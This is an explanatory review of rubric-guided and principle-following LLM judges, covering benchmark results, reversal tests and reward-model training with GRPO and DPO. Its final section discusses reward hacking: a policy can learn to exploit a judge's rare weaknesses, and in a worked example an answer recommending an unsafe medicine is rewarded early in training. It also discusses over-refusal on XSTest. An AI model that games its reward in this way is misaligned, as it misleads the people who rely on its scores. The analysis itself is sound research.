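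| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The judges clearly respond to rubrics, but GPT-5 rated a rubric partly by how well it distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. Part of the difference therefore arises because a "good" rubric is partly defined as one that favours the right answer.

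To address this, the researchers train the judge to assess the rubric first. They label a rubric helpful if it pushed an untrained judge towards the right verdict, and misleading if it pushed the judge away from it. They train the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics, and reward the judge for reaching the right verdict and for identifying which kind of rubric it has. In use, the judge discards any rubric it classifies as misleading and judges again without one.

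With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 78.5 over four benchmarks, compared with 74.7 for an ordinary trained judge and 75.6 for the ordinary judge with self-generated rubrics. Its main benefit is robustness to bad rubrics. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while the new judge's fell from 76% to 70%.

This protection has a drawback for anyone who wants to set the criteria. In training, a rubric counts as "misleading" if it leads the judge away from the dataset's label. If the labellers preferred long answers, a user's request for brevity could have the same effect, and the judge might discard it.

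### When a rubric helps and when it hurts

Some simple arithmetic explains why the same practice can raise accuracy in one study and lower it in another. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy without a rubric. Suppose the rubric corrects a share $h$ of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,h-a\,d$$

If a rubric corrects 30% of wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of right ones, a judge that starts at 40% accuracy gains 14 points, because it has many errors to correct, while one that starts at 90% loses 6. In practice the two rates, $h$ and $d$, differ between tasks, but the formula fits the results for GPT-OSS-120B. Its own rubrics raised its score on RubricBench from 55.2 to 59.0 and lowered its average on the more ordinary benchmarks from 87.0 to 78.5.

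Judges that score low without rubrics don't always improve with them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B fell from 57.04 to 50.63 on RewardBench 2 when it judged by its own rubrics. The Rubric-ARM judge, though trained to use rubrics, also fell slightly with them, from 62.0 to 60.8. Scores without rubrics on this benchmark vary with the set-up (Qwen3-8B scores 69.7 in *C2*), so only comparisons within one study are safe.

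Yue and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show where rubrics help. The last column is for their own method:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | No rubric | Own rubric | Domain guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise instructions | 45.0 | 56.7 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics | 70.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 |
| Focus (staying on the question) | 88.6 | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| Factuality | 69.1 | 65.0 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 68.0 | 60.9 | 96.4 |
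| Mean | 68.3 | 68.7 | 86.8 |

The mean hardly changes, because a gain of almost 12 points on precise instructions offsets the losses on factuality and safety. As with OpenRubrics, rubrics help most where a requirement can be copied from the prompt. Writing a criterion for a factual question requires knowing which fact an answer is likely to get wrong. For a dangerous request, a rubric that lists what the user asked for rewards complying when the model should refuse.

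Yue and colleagues also had a model classify failed judgements by Qwen3-8B. The most common problem was a missing criterion (34.2%), followed by criteria that were too rigid or didn't fit the case (24.1%). They attribute both mainly to writing the rubric without seeing the answers. Telling the judge to treat the rubric as a suggestion didn't solve the problem.

Instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt, the judge can use one guide for a whole domain, containing a procedure for comparing answers and a list of principles. A model writes several versions of the guide from 100 labelled cases and keeps the one that performs best on them. On the remaining cases, the guides raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.0 to 70.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3 to 86.8.

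The 100 cases come from the same part of the benchmark as the test cases, so they also give the judge information about which responses the labels favour. In safety, where self-written rubrics hurt performance most, this was enough to raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 96.4. The model could evidently recognise appropriate refusals once the guide described when a response should refuse.

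## Can a user choose the principles, and does the model obey them?

Anyone can type "be concise" into a judge's prompt, but they control the judge only if it then prefers concise answers. User control has four parts:

- The judge accepts a principle at the time of use, without retraining.
- Its verdict changes when the principle changes. On the ice question, "be concise" selects the short answer and "explain fully" selects the long one.
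- It respects priorities. Under "correctness first, then brevity", a short false answer loses to a long true one.
- It adds no criteria of its own. Under "be concise", headings and bullet points earn nothing.

### Accepting a principle

Wang and colleagues describe the self-generated rubrics of DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 as "not user-controllable", because users can't specify or swap in their own principles. But Anugraha and colleagues mark RM-R1's rubrics as customizable in a table comparing R3 with earlier judges.

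DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are both language models that read an ordinary text prompt, so a user can give them principles. DeepSeek-GRM's prompt already includes four criteria that its developers wrote, and a user could replace them. A user could also paste a finished rubric into RM-R1's prompt and tell the model to skip writing its own. The claim by Wang and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that these models can't take a principle at all.

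But neither model was trained to follow a user's principles. Both were rewarded for matching a dataset's label, whatever criteria they had written, and their training never included cases where a user's principle should change which answer they chose. If a user adds "be concise" to DeepSeek-GRM's standard prompt, the prompt still contains the criterion "level of detail", which conflicts with that instruction.

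So a user can supply a principle to either model, but the model's training doesn't ensure that its verdict will follow that principle. It might anyway, since language models follow many instructions they weren't specifically trained on. Testing this requires cases where following the principle would lead to a different verdict than general good judgement.

### The reversal test

Take two answers, $A$ and $B$, and two opposed principles. $A$ is the right choice under $p$ and $B$ is the right choice under $p'$. The test includes the pair twice, once with each principle. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge picks $A$ under $p$, and $b$ the probability that it picks $A$ under $p'$. Its expected accuracy over the two items is

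$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

A judge that ignores the principle has $a=b$, so it scores exactly 50%, even if it favours the answer most people prefer, the longer answer or the first one. Every point above 50% comes from the judge changing its choices when the principle changes. A score of 80%, for example, means that $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.6 on average.

Most benchmarks can't distinguish a judge that obeys the principle from one that picks the popular answer. Let $m$ be the share of items on which the principle favours the answer that people would prefer anyway. A judge that ignores every principle and always picks the popular answer scores $m$, so if $m$ is 90%, a judge can score 90% without obeying any principle.

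The two principles also have to be reasonable. "Prefer the false answer" would reverse many labels, but few users would ever want it.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset of this kind for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They start from a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many judgements about answers are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

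Their dataset has more than 20,000 examples, and every context has an alternative that reverses the preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours an essay with verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other favours one on the economic impact on the food industry. In the only earlier dataset with stated contexts, the preferred answer was usually the one people would have preferred without the context.

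Pitis and colleagues found that existing models used the context to some extent but sometimes did not fully consider it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on reversals, and it did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples, and the researchers accepted fairly easy ones to avoid ambiguous labels. Vague or unusual principles from real users would probably be harder to follow.

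Reversals therefore work as both training data and a test, as SALMON had also found. The two principle-following benchmarks released with RewardAnything and RLBFF in 2025 don't use reversals.

### RABench

Yu and colleagues built RABench from the 50 principles they had kept out of RewardAnything's training. They took prompts from RewardBench, without its answers or labels, and asked ten language models to answer them according to a given principle. The four models that had labelled RewardAnything's training data then scored and ranked the answers, and the same program merged their rankings. Two people checked each merged ranking, and the team kept only the rankings that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

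| Judge | Pairs in the right order (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything started from | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all helped to set the labels, so part of GPT-4.1's score is agreement with itself. RewardAnything was trained on labels from the same four models and has a similar advantage. Gemini's low score is surprising because it also voted on the answers. Its rankings correlate with the labels almost as well as GPT-4.1's (0.60 against 0.65), so some of its pairs may have been marked wrong because its output was incomplete or unreadable.

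The human check removes bad labels, but the annotators only accepted or rejected a finished ranking, and seeing it first may have influenced their judgment. Rankings that people made from scratch would be a more independent standard.

The last row of the table is the most informative about control. Without any principle, the judge still ordered two thirds of the pairs correctly, but it would have scored only 50% on a reversal test. As in RewardAnything's training data, stronger models tend to write the answers that follow the principle best, so general quality predicts much of the ranking.

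RewardAnything scored 14.5 points higher with principles, which is substantial evidence that its verdicts depend on them. The size of the effect is uncertain because Yu and colleagues removed the principles from training as well as from the test. The model trained without principles had to learn rankings that depended on instructions it couldn't see, which may have damaged its general judgement. A cleaner experiment would give the finished model the wrong principle without retraining it. If its score then fell well below 67%, it would be following the wrong principle, as a controllable judge should.

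### PrincipleBench

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from unreleased annotations collected for HelpSteer3. Annotators had marked whether each answer had certain faults, such as incorrect information or repetition. The researchers reworded each fault as a principle, such as "avoidance of repetition". They kept a pair of answers only if all three annotators agreed that one satisfied the principle and the other didn't, which left 487 pairs.

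RLBFF's scalar model, which reads the principle, scored 91.6%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 89.5% with no principle at all. The percentages for each principle correspond to these numbers of correct choices:

| Principle | Pairs | RLBFF, scalar | Bradley-Terry, no principle | RewardAnything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 32 | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 94 | 84 | 86 | 58 |
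| Relevance | 59 | 56 | 53 | 37 |
| No repetition | 39 | 39 | 35 | 32 |
| Right language | 24 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Essential information | 89 | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| All requirements met | 150 | 135 | 136 | 113 |
| Total | 487 | 446 | 436 | 358 |

Hardly anyone wants an answer that is unclear, false or in the wrong language, so the answer that satisfies the principle is usually the better one overall. A model that judges overall quality well can therefore pick it without reading the principle. In the earlier formula, $m$ is at least about 0.9, so reading the principle can help on at most about a tenth of the pairs.

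RLBFF's lead over the Bradley-Terry model is ten pairs, four of them on repetition. Both models judged the same pairs, so whether the lead is statistically significant depends on how often they disagreed. At the usual 5% level, a lead of ten is significant only if they disagreed on about 26 pairs or fewer. The table implies at least 16 disagreements, and the totals allow as many as 92. If the two scores had come from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −1.6 to 5.7 points.

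RewardAnything scored 73.5% and R3 67.2%, far below a model that had no principle to follow. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule. Judges that see both answers together have to choose correctly in both orders, while a model that scores each answer separately only has to be right once. Random guessing would score 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

If a judge always gets a share $k$ of the pairs right and guesses at random each time on the rest, it scores $k+(1-k)/4$ under the double rule and $k+(1-k)/2$ under the single rule. RewardAnything's 73.5% would then be about 82% under the single rule, and R3's 67.2% about 78%. If the judges instead always pick the first answer on the remaining pairs, the equivalents are 87% and 84%. Both judges still score below the Bradley-Terry model's 89.5%, but RewardAnything's gap to it shrinks from 16 points to between 3 and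 7.

RLBFF's own generative version got only 83.8% even though it scores each answer separately, so the scoring rule can't explain its result. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness, especially in mathematics and science, and too little to qualities such as clarity. If so, the judge is adding a criterion of its own, which is a failure of the fourth part of control. The two RLBFF versions also started from different base models, which may explain some of the difference.

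A researcher could use the same annotations to build a real reversal test by finding pairs in which one answer is accurate but repetitive and the other is inaccurate but not repetitive. The first answer should win under "accuracy of facts" and the second under "avoidance of repetition", both of which are principles that users might choose.

### Changing the principle and keeping the answers

Wang and colleagues did run one experiment that changes only the principle. Their scalar model normally received a different principle for each part of a benchmark. In the experiment, it received "accuracy of information" for every item. Its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9:

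| Part of JudgeBench | Usual principle | Usual score | Score with "accuracy of information" | Pairs lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | accuracy | 74.0 | 70.1 | 6 |
| Reasoning | ethical compliance | 74.5 | 69.4 | 5 |
| Mathematics | correctness of answer | 82.1 | 76.8 | 3 |
| Coding | instruction compliance | 81.0 | 69.1 | 5 |

The principle clearly affects the model's judgments, since nothing else changed, but a model that followed its principle would not produce this pattern. On the knowledge questions, the principle changed from "accuracy" to "accuracy of information", two wordings of the same idea that RLBFF's own agreement filter aims to match. The model still got six fewer pairs right, and no other change in the table caused a larger drop.

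The results on the reasoning items are even stranger. If the model really received "ethical compliance" as the principle for these logic problems, an irrelevant principle worked better than a relevant one.

The RM-Bench results are more consistent with the model obeying the principle. The overall score fell from 83.6 to 81.9, mostly because the safety score fell from 96.9 to 92.2. Unlike the usual principles, "accuracy of information" includes no hint about which requests to refuse. On the hard pairs, where wrong answers look more polished, the score fell by less than a point, so the model's resistance to polish seems to come mainly from its training rather than from a well-chosen principle.

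The researchers themselves chose the usual principles as the best descriptions of each part of a benchmark. "Ethical compliance" could be a mistake in the published list, or a phrase that someone kept because it scored well. The distinction matters because replacing a word with a synonym can move the score by four points. A team that tries several wordings on the test items and keeps the best will report a higher score than a user can expect, since a user has no answer key for comparing wordings.

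These scores, like RewardAnything's result on RM-Bench, show how well a judge performs when its principle suits the test. A user's first attempt at a principle may work less well.

### Reversing a medical criterion

Two studies from 2026 change a criterion and keep the answers the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) is the more discouraging. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations, had a small language model rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite, and checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the same answer against both versions, so an answer that met the original criterion should have failed the reversed one.

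The verdict changed correctly in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and in 32.2% when Llama had. If a share $f$ of verdicts change correctly and the rest stay the same, accuracy on the reversal test is $(1+f)/2$, because each unchanged verdict is right for one version and wrong for the other. Accuracy would then be about 58% on Gemma's answers and 66% on Llama's, not far above the 50% for a judge that ignores the criterion.

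However, some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. For example, the criterion "warns that honey can cause botulism in babies" might be reversed to "says that honey is safe for babies". An answer that never mentions honey meets neither, so the judge should mark both as unmet. Weak answers leave a lot out, and the Gemma and Llama models in this study were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

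The judge also seems weak at checking criteria of any kind. Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and paired an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge distinguished them in only 37.7% of 493 cases. A judge that often fails to detect whether an answer meets a criterion will also miss many reversals, even if it takes every criterion into account. The researchers say their findings don't reflect a limit of model capacity, but testing a single 7-billion-parameter judge can't establish that.

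A classifier that read only the criteria, and not the answers, could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. This alone doesn't prove bias, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, more answers will meet "mentions seeing a doctor" than "gives the correct starting dose", and a classifier can learn that.

### Reversing one criterion in a rubric

The results are more encouraging for LatentGRM, a judge that Yuan, Liang and colleagues trained on the OpenRubrics data (*Judging in Latent Space*, 2026). It reads a rubric and two answers, produces a series of vectors instead of a written assessment, and then names the better answer. The series is about a ninth as long as the text would be.

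The researchers took 398 pairs from RewardBench and prepared three versions of each rubric. The first was the original. In the second, a language model paraphrased one criterion. In the third, it changed the meaning of that criterion to favour a particular answer. A separate call to the same language model checked the edits and had to agree on which answer the new criterion favoured.

One pair closely resembles the ice example. A user asks who created Superman. One answer names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster in a single sentence, and the other adds the character's first appearance and publisher. The original criterion requires a concise answer without unnecessary elaboration. The paraphrase requires a brief one without extraneous information, and the altered version requires details beyond the minimum.

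Write $b$ for the answer that the altered criterion favours and $\bar b$ for the other. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the judge leaned towards $b$:

$$D=\log\Pr(b)-\log\Pr(\bar b)$$

Changing the meaning of one criterion raised $D$ by 4.58 on average, and the paraphrase had a much smaller effect. An increase of 4.58 multiplies the odds by almost 100, which would move a judge from 50% to 99% in favour of $b$, or from 1% to about 50%.

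The average does not show how many verdicts changed, because half the pairs could have moved by 9 and the other half not at all. Some verdicts should stay the same, since the rubric's other criteria may still favour the other answer. But the shift is in the right direction and depends more on meaning than on wording, as the second part of control requires.

A further experiment tested whether the vectors affect the judge's decision or merely accompany one made straight from the prompt. The researchers restored the original rubric in the prompt and inserted the vectors that the judge had produced under the altered one. $D$ still rose by 2.75, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 94%. Much of the criterion's effect therefore passes through the judge's intermediate steps. For judges that write out their reasons, the equivalent experiment would be to swap in a critique written under another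 rubric.

LatentGRM's developers trained it to judge by rubrics, while Bagaria and colleagues used a general model without such training. That may explain the contrast between the two studies, but they also differ in subject matter, the kind of verdict and how they measured change.

### When the verdict should stay the same

A judge that responds to everything in its prompt would pass a reversal test but still be hard to control. Its verdict should also stay the same when a user rewords a principle without changing its meaning.

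*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbers on a rubric's levels, so that 1 becomes the best score instead of 5, while leaving the descriptions unchanged. The researchers convert the new scores back to the old scale and compare them with the originals. Because a judge's scores can vary between runs, they also run it twice on the same rubric and count only the disagreement beyond that variation. The renumbering affected every judge in the study to some degree, and GPT-4o-mini was the most affected on three benchmarks. The judges evidently associate high numbers with good answers, even when the rubric defines the numbers otherwise.

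A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which others it considers at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference*. For example, the short answer about ice might pass "is easy to understand" when that is the only criterion, but fail it when the rubric also has a criterion about hydrogen bonds. HealthBench avoids this by checking one criterion at a time, which requires many more calls to the judge.

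RM-Bench offers a way to measure one criterion that judges often add for themselves, which is polish. Because polish favours the correct answer on the easy pairs and the wrong one on the hard pairs, the gap between the two scores indicates how much presentation influences a judge:

| Judge | Principle supplied | Easy | Hard | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, from the RLBFF study | none | 89.2 | 64.2 | 25.0 |
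| Qwen3-8B, untrained | none | 80.1 | 63.5 | 16.6 |
| R3, 14B | none | 91.4 | 77.1 | 14.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B reasoning version | none | 89.5 | 76.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | correctness before presentation | 85.7 | 69.5 | 16.2 |
| RewardAnything | correctness before presentation | 89.4 | 84.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | correctness before presentation | 76.4 | 74.4 | 2.0 |
| RLBFF, scalar | chosen for each domain | 85.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 |

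The two rows for Qwen3-8B are the most informative. The gap was 16.6 points when Anugraha and colleagues tested it without a principle about presentation, and 2.0 points when Yu and colleagues tested it with one. The studies used different prompts and averaged the domains differently, so the comparison is rough, but the large difference suggests that an ordinary language model can set polish aside when told to. RewardAnything's training made the judge much more accurate, with a gain of ten points on the hard pairs, but did not narrow the gap.

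Other models don't respond as well. GPT-4.1 ranked first on RABench but still had a gap of 16.2 points when given the same principle. A high score for following principles about tone or structure evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore a criterion the user has ruled out.

### Conflicting principles

Users often want several things at once, and a judge can obey them only if they say which matters most. *RubricBench* found that judges given human-written rubrics sometimes treat a requirement as optional or change the priorities. In their experiment on priorities, Yu and colleagues vary the instructions more systematically, testing five principles on the same hard pairs from RM-Bench. The principles range from considering only correctness to considering only length.

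RewardAnything did worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight, and the researchers concluded that the judge had trouble with unclear priorities. The principle's wording suggests another explanation. The best answers are defined as both long and correct, and lacking either quality is a fault, but the next part reads "Worst responses are short and concise," with no mention of correctness.

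On the hard pairs, the correct answer is the short one, and that last sentence counts against it. The lower score may therefore mean that the model followed the instruction.

At the far end of the range, the principle is to prefer only long answers and ignore accuracy. A judge that follows it should score close to zero, because RM-Bench's labels still favor the correct answer. The two extremes form a reversal test, since they apply opposite principles to the same pairs. RewardAnything's 82.5 under "only correctness" is evidence of control to the extent that its score under "only length" is low.

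Testing whether a model follows a user's priorities requires labels made for that purpose. For "correctness first, then brevity", the test would include pairs with a longer correct answer and a shorter incorrect one, where the correct answer should win, and pairs with two correct answers, where the shorter should win. Reversing the principle to "brevity first, then correctness" should change the verdicts on the first group but not on the second.

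### One user's own criteria

None of these benchmarks has individual users write a principle and choose between answers, then compares their choices with the judge's. RLBFF took PrincipleBench's principles from an annotation form, and those in RABench come from the research team. A judge could follow such principles well and still misread what a particular person means by "concise".

The closest work is again by Pitis and colleagues, who divide a judge's error into two parts. Let $c$ be what the user wants and $\hat c$ what the judge takes them to want. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers under $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the judge's estimate of it. Then

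$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the judge's error when it has the right principle. The second is the error from using the wrong one. Suppose a user wants brevity and would rate the short answer about ice 3 points above the long one. With the right principle, the judge scores the short answer 2 points higher. If it wrongly infers that the user wants detail, it scores the long answer 1 point higher. The total error is then 4 points, of which 1 comes from misapplying the right principle and 3 from inferring the wrong one.

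A user removes the second term by stating the principle in full. The most complete statement would give the preferred answer itself, which would leave the judge little room for error but require the user to do all the work.

A user profile takes much less effort because one description serves for every prompt. Pitis and colleagues found that judges were most accurate with a specific criterion, followed by a description of the user's situation, then a general profile. They also found that a model could infer a good profile from as few as 16 to 32 of a user's choices, so the user doesn't have to write anything. But a profile inferred from past choices may not predict the next one. Someone who nearly always picks the short answer may still want a full explanation of a medical test result, and would have to ask for it.

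## What happens when a model is trained on these rewards?

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy keeps writing new ones, and every update moves it towards answers the judge scores highly. If a judge has a weakness that affects one answer in a hundred, the policy can learn to write that kind of answer all the time.

### From a judgement to an update

At each step the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets, a formula turns those decisions into one number per answer, and GRPO makes the answers with above-average numbers more probable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum. With $w_k$ and $z_k$ as in HealthBench's formula (the points of criterion $k$, and 1 or 0 for whether the answer does what it describes), the reward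 is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k z_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-z_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Unlike in HealthBench's score, an answer earns points for avoiding a fault. For the three answers about giving honey to a baby, the formula works out as follows:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns about botulism (+10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care (+7) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
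| Suggests safe relief (+3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends an unsafe cough medicine (−8) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 21/28 = 0.75 | 20/28 = 0.71 | 0 |
| Advantage in GRPO | +0.76 | +0.65 | −1.41 |

For any one prompt, this reward is HealthBench's score shifted and rescaled. GRPO cancels both changes, so the two formulas lead to the same update.

Answer 2 recommends an unsafe medicine, but its advantage is nearly as large as Answer 1's because Answer 3 scores so low. Training therefore makes answers like Answer 2 more common at first. Once the policy stops writing answers like Answer 3, in a group with one copy each of Answers 1 and 2, Answer 1 has an advantage of +1 and Answer 2 has −1, so training starts to make answers like Answer 2 less common.

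A reward given only for a perfect answer would be 0 for all three answers, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make this argument for weighted criteria, which give partial credit, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

RLBFF uses one principle per training example, so it has no scores to add up. Its reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Two answers almost never get the same score, so nearly every group of answers provides a training signal. This reward also gives extra weight to confident verdicts, including any that are wrong. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, answers with a "Yes" probability above 99% had 3.3 times the average influence on the update, compared with 1.9 times when the reward was the probability itself.

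The policy in RLBFF never receives the principle as input. It learns behavior that satisfies the principles in the training data. Changing that behavior requires retraining, although a user can still ask for a short answer in the prompt.

### What the judging costs

RLBFF's scalar model generates one token (a word or part of a word) per answer, while Wang and colleagues say reasoning judges generate thousands per sample. Their best policy came after 170 training steps, each with 128 prompts and four answers per prompt, for a total of about 87,000 answers. Scoring these one after another would take about two and a half hours at a tenth of a second each, or ten days at ten seconds each. Developers run many judgements in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the computing cost.

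Training the scalar model took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, and training the generative one took 512 hours. Training the policy with the generative model took another 864 hours.

The number of calls also depends on how many answers the judge compares at once:

| Form of judging | 4 answers | 10 answers | 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 6 | 45 | 120 |
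| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 12 | 90 | 240 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, and Yu and colleagues argue that this makes pairwise judges such as RM-R1 impractical for GRPO, especially if each comparison involves long reasoning. A sorting procedure needs only about 25, provided that the judge's preferences never form a cycle. RewardAnything ranks the whole list in one call, with its output capped at 2,048 tokens, but it remains open to position bias because it reads all the answers together.

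### RewardAnything: one principle and 2,000 prompts

Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to change how Qwen3-8B handles sensitive requests. They wrote one principle with several goals: refuse harmful requests, don't refuse harmless ones, and when refusing, be gentle and offer an alternative. They then trained the model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, without using its preference labels.

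The RewardAnything paper compares two copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the same prompts, one with RewardAnything and the other with Skywork, a scalar reward model chosen for its leading score on RM-Bench's safety items. It tests both on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The copy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original model or the Skywork copy. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark.

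The training method and prompts were the same, but the two reward models differ in their training data and in whether they reason. Skywork also did not receive the principle, which described the gentle refusals the researchers wanted. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can describe a behaviour in a paragraph and get a policy that shows more of it. To isolate the effect of the principle, Yu and colleagues would have needed to train a third policy with RewardAnything and a vague principle such as "good responses are preferred".

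### RLBFF: a principle-based reward against Bradley-Terry

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, once with their generative reward model and once with a Bradley-Terry model:

| Version of Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| RLBFF reward | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |

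Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult prompts, mostly on coding and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini, which by definition scores 50. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5 points either way, so the 8-point lead over the Bradley-Terry policy is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

The two reward models differ in more than their use of principles. Only the RLBFF model reasons before scoring, and they started from different base models. The reasoning alone could account for much of the lead on a benchmark full of coding and mathematics.

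RLBFF's scalar version would have been a better comparison with the Bradley-Terry model, since the two share a base model and neither reasons. Wang and colleagues used the scalar version to train Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-32B, and Llama's Arena Hard score rose from 5.7 to 11.9 and its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2. But they report no Bradley-Terry run for Llama, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the principles either. Training Qwen3-32B with the scalar version would provide the missing comparison.

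Part of the Arena Hard gain could also come from the length and formatting of the answers. The benchmark has an optional correction for both, which Wang and colleagues left out because it gave unstable results. DeepSeek-R1's corrected score was 58.0 on the official leaderboard but 50.1 when they reran the same script.

### R3: learning from pairs

Anugraha and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs and needs no score for each answer. With $\pi$ for the policy's probability of an answer and $\pi_0$ for its probability before training, DPO minimises

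$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected one $y_l$, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, the prompts came from the English part of HelpSteer3, and several judges took turns supplying the preferences:

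| Judge | Parameters | MT-Bench | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | | 5.75 | 15.70 |
| RM-R1, reasoning version | 14B | 5.98 | 20.42 |
| RM-R1, reasoning version | 32B | 6.01 | 22.28 |
| R3 | 4B | 5.95 | 22.00 |
| R3 | 8B | 6.13 | 21.67 |
| R3 | 14B | 6.20 | 23.45 |
| Nemotron, multilingual | 49B | 6.20 | 23.30 |

Training on rewards from the 14-billion-parameter R3 produced the best WildBench score, 1.2 points ahead of training on rewards from an RM-R1 with more than twice as many parameters. That lead is small compared with the gain from using any judge in the table, which was at least 4.7 points.

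The result is weak evidence about the effect of criteria. R3's usual rubric for a pair of responses is a template that contains no criteria, and the published prompt for this version of RM-R1 doesn't include an instruction to write a rubric. The two judges also differ in their base models, training data and training method.

Anugraha and colleagues also tried GRPO, with R3 scoring each answer separately. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the WildBench score rose from 12.66 to 18.72 with four answers per prompt, and to 22.68 with sixteen. The larger judge had better benchmark scores but trained a worse policy, which scored 19.32 with eight answers and 18.65 with sixteen. They suspect that R3's scores are poorly calibrated, which hurts GRPO more than DPO because GRPO uses the size of each score. Ties may also contribute, since a judge with a five-point scale will often give several answers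 the same score.

They conclude that DPO generally works better and more stably. However, the same untrained policy scores 15.70 in the DPO comparison and 12.66 in the GRPO comparison, so the two methods can be compared only roughly, by their gains. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy gains 6.0 points from DPO and 10.0 from GRPO with sixteen answers. DPO has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 4 hours on four H100 chips, against 88 for that GRPO run.

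### Rubrics against a single rating

None of these three experiments isolates the effect of the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) comes closer, because its baseline also uses a language model as the judge, but has it give each answer one overall rating. In the rubric method, a model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric with four kinds of items. "Essential" items are facts or safety checks without which the answer fails, "important" items cover reasoning and completeness, "optional" items cover style and extra depth, and "pitfall" items cover common mistakes. The policy then trains on the rubric scores.

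*Rubrics as Rewards* reports that its best way of combining rubric items beat the baselines by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.39. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so a policy trained on checklists may simply have learned to cover more of the points that checklists contain. GPQA-Diamond doesn't grade by rubric, and the gain there was much smaller.

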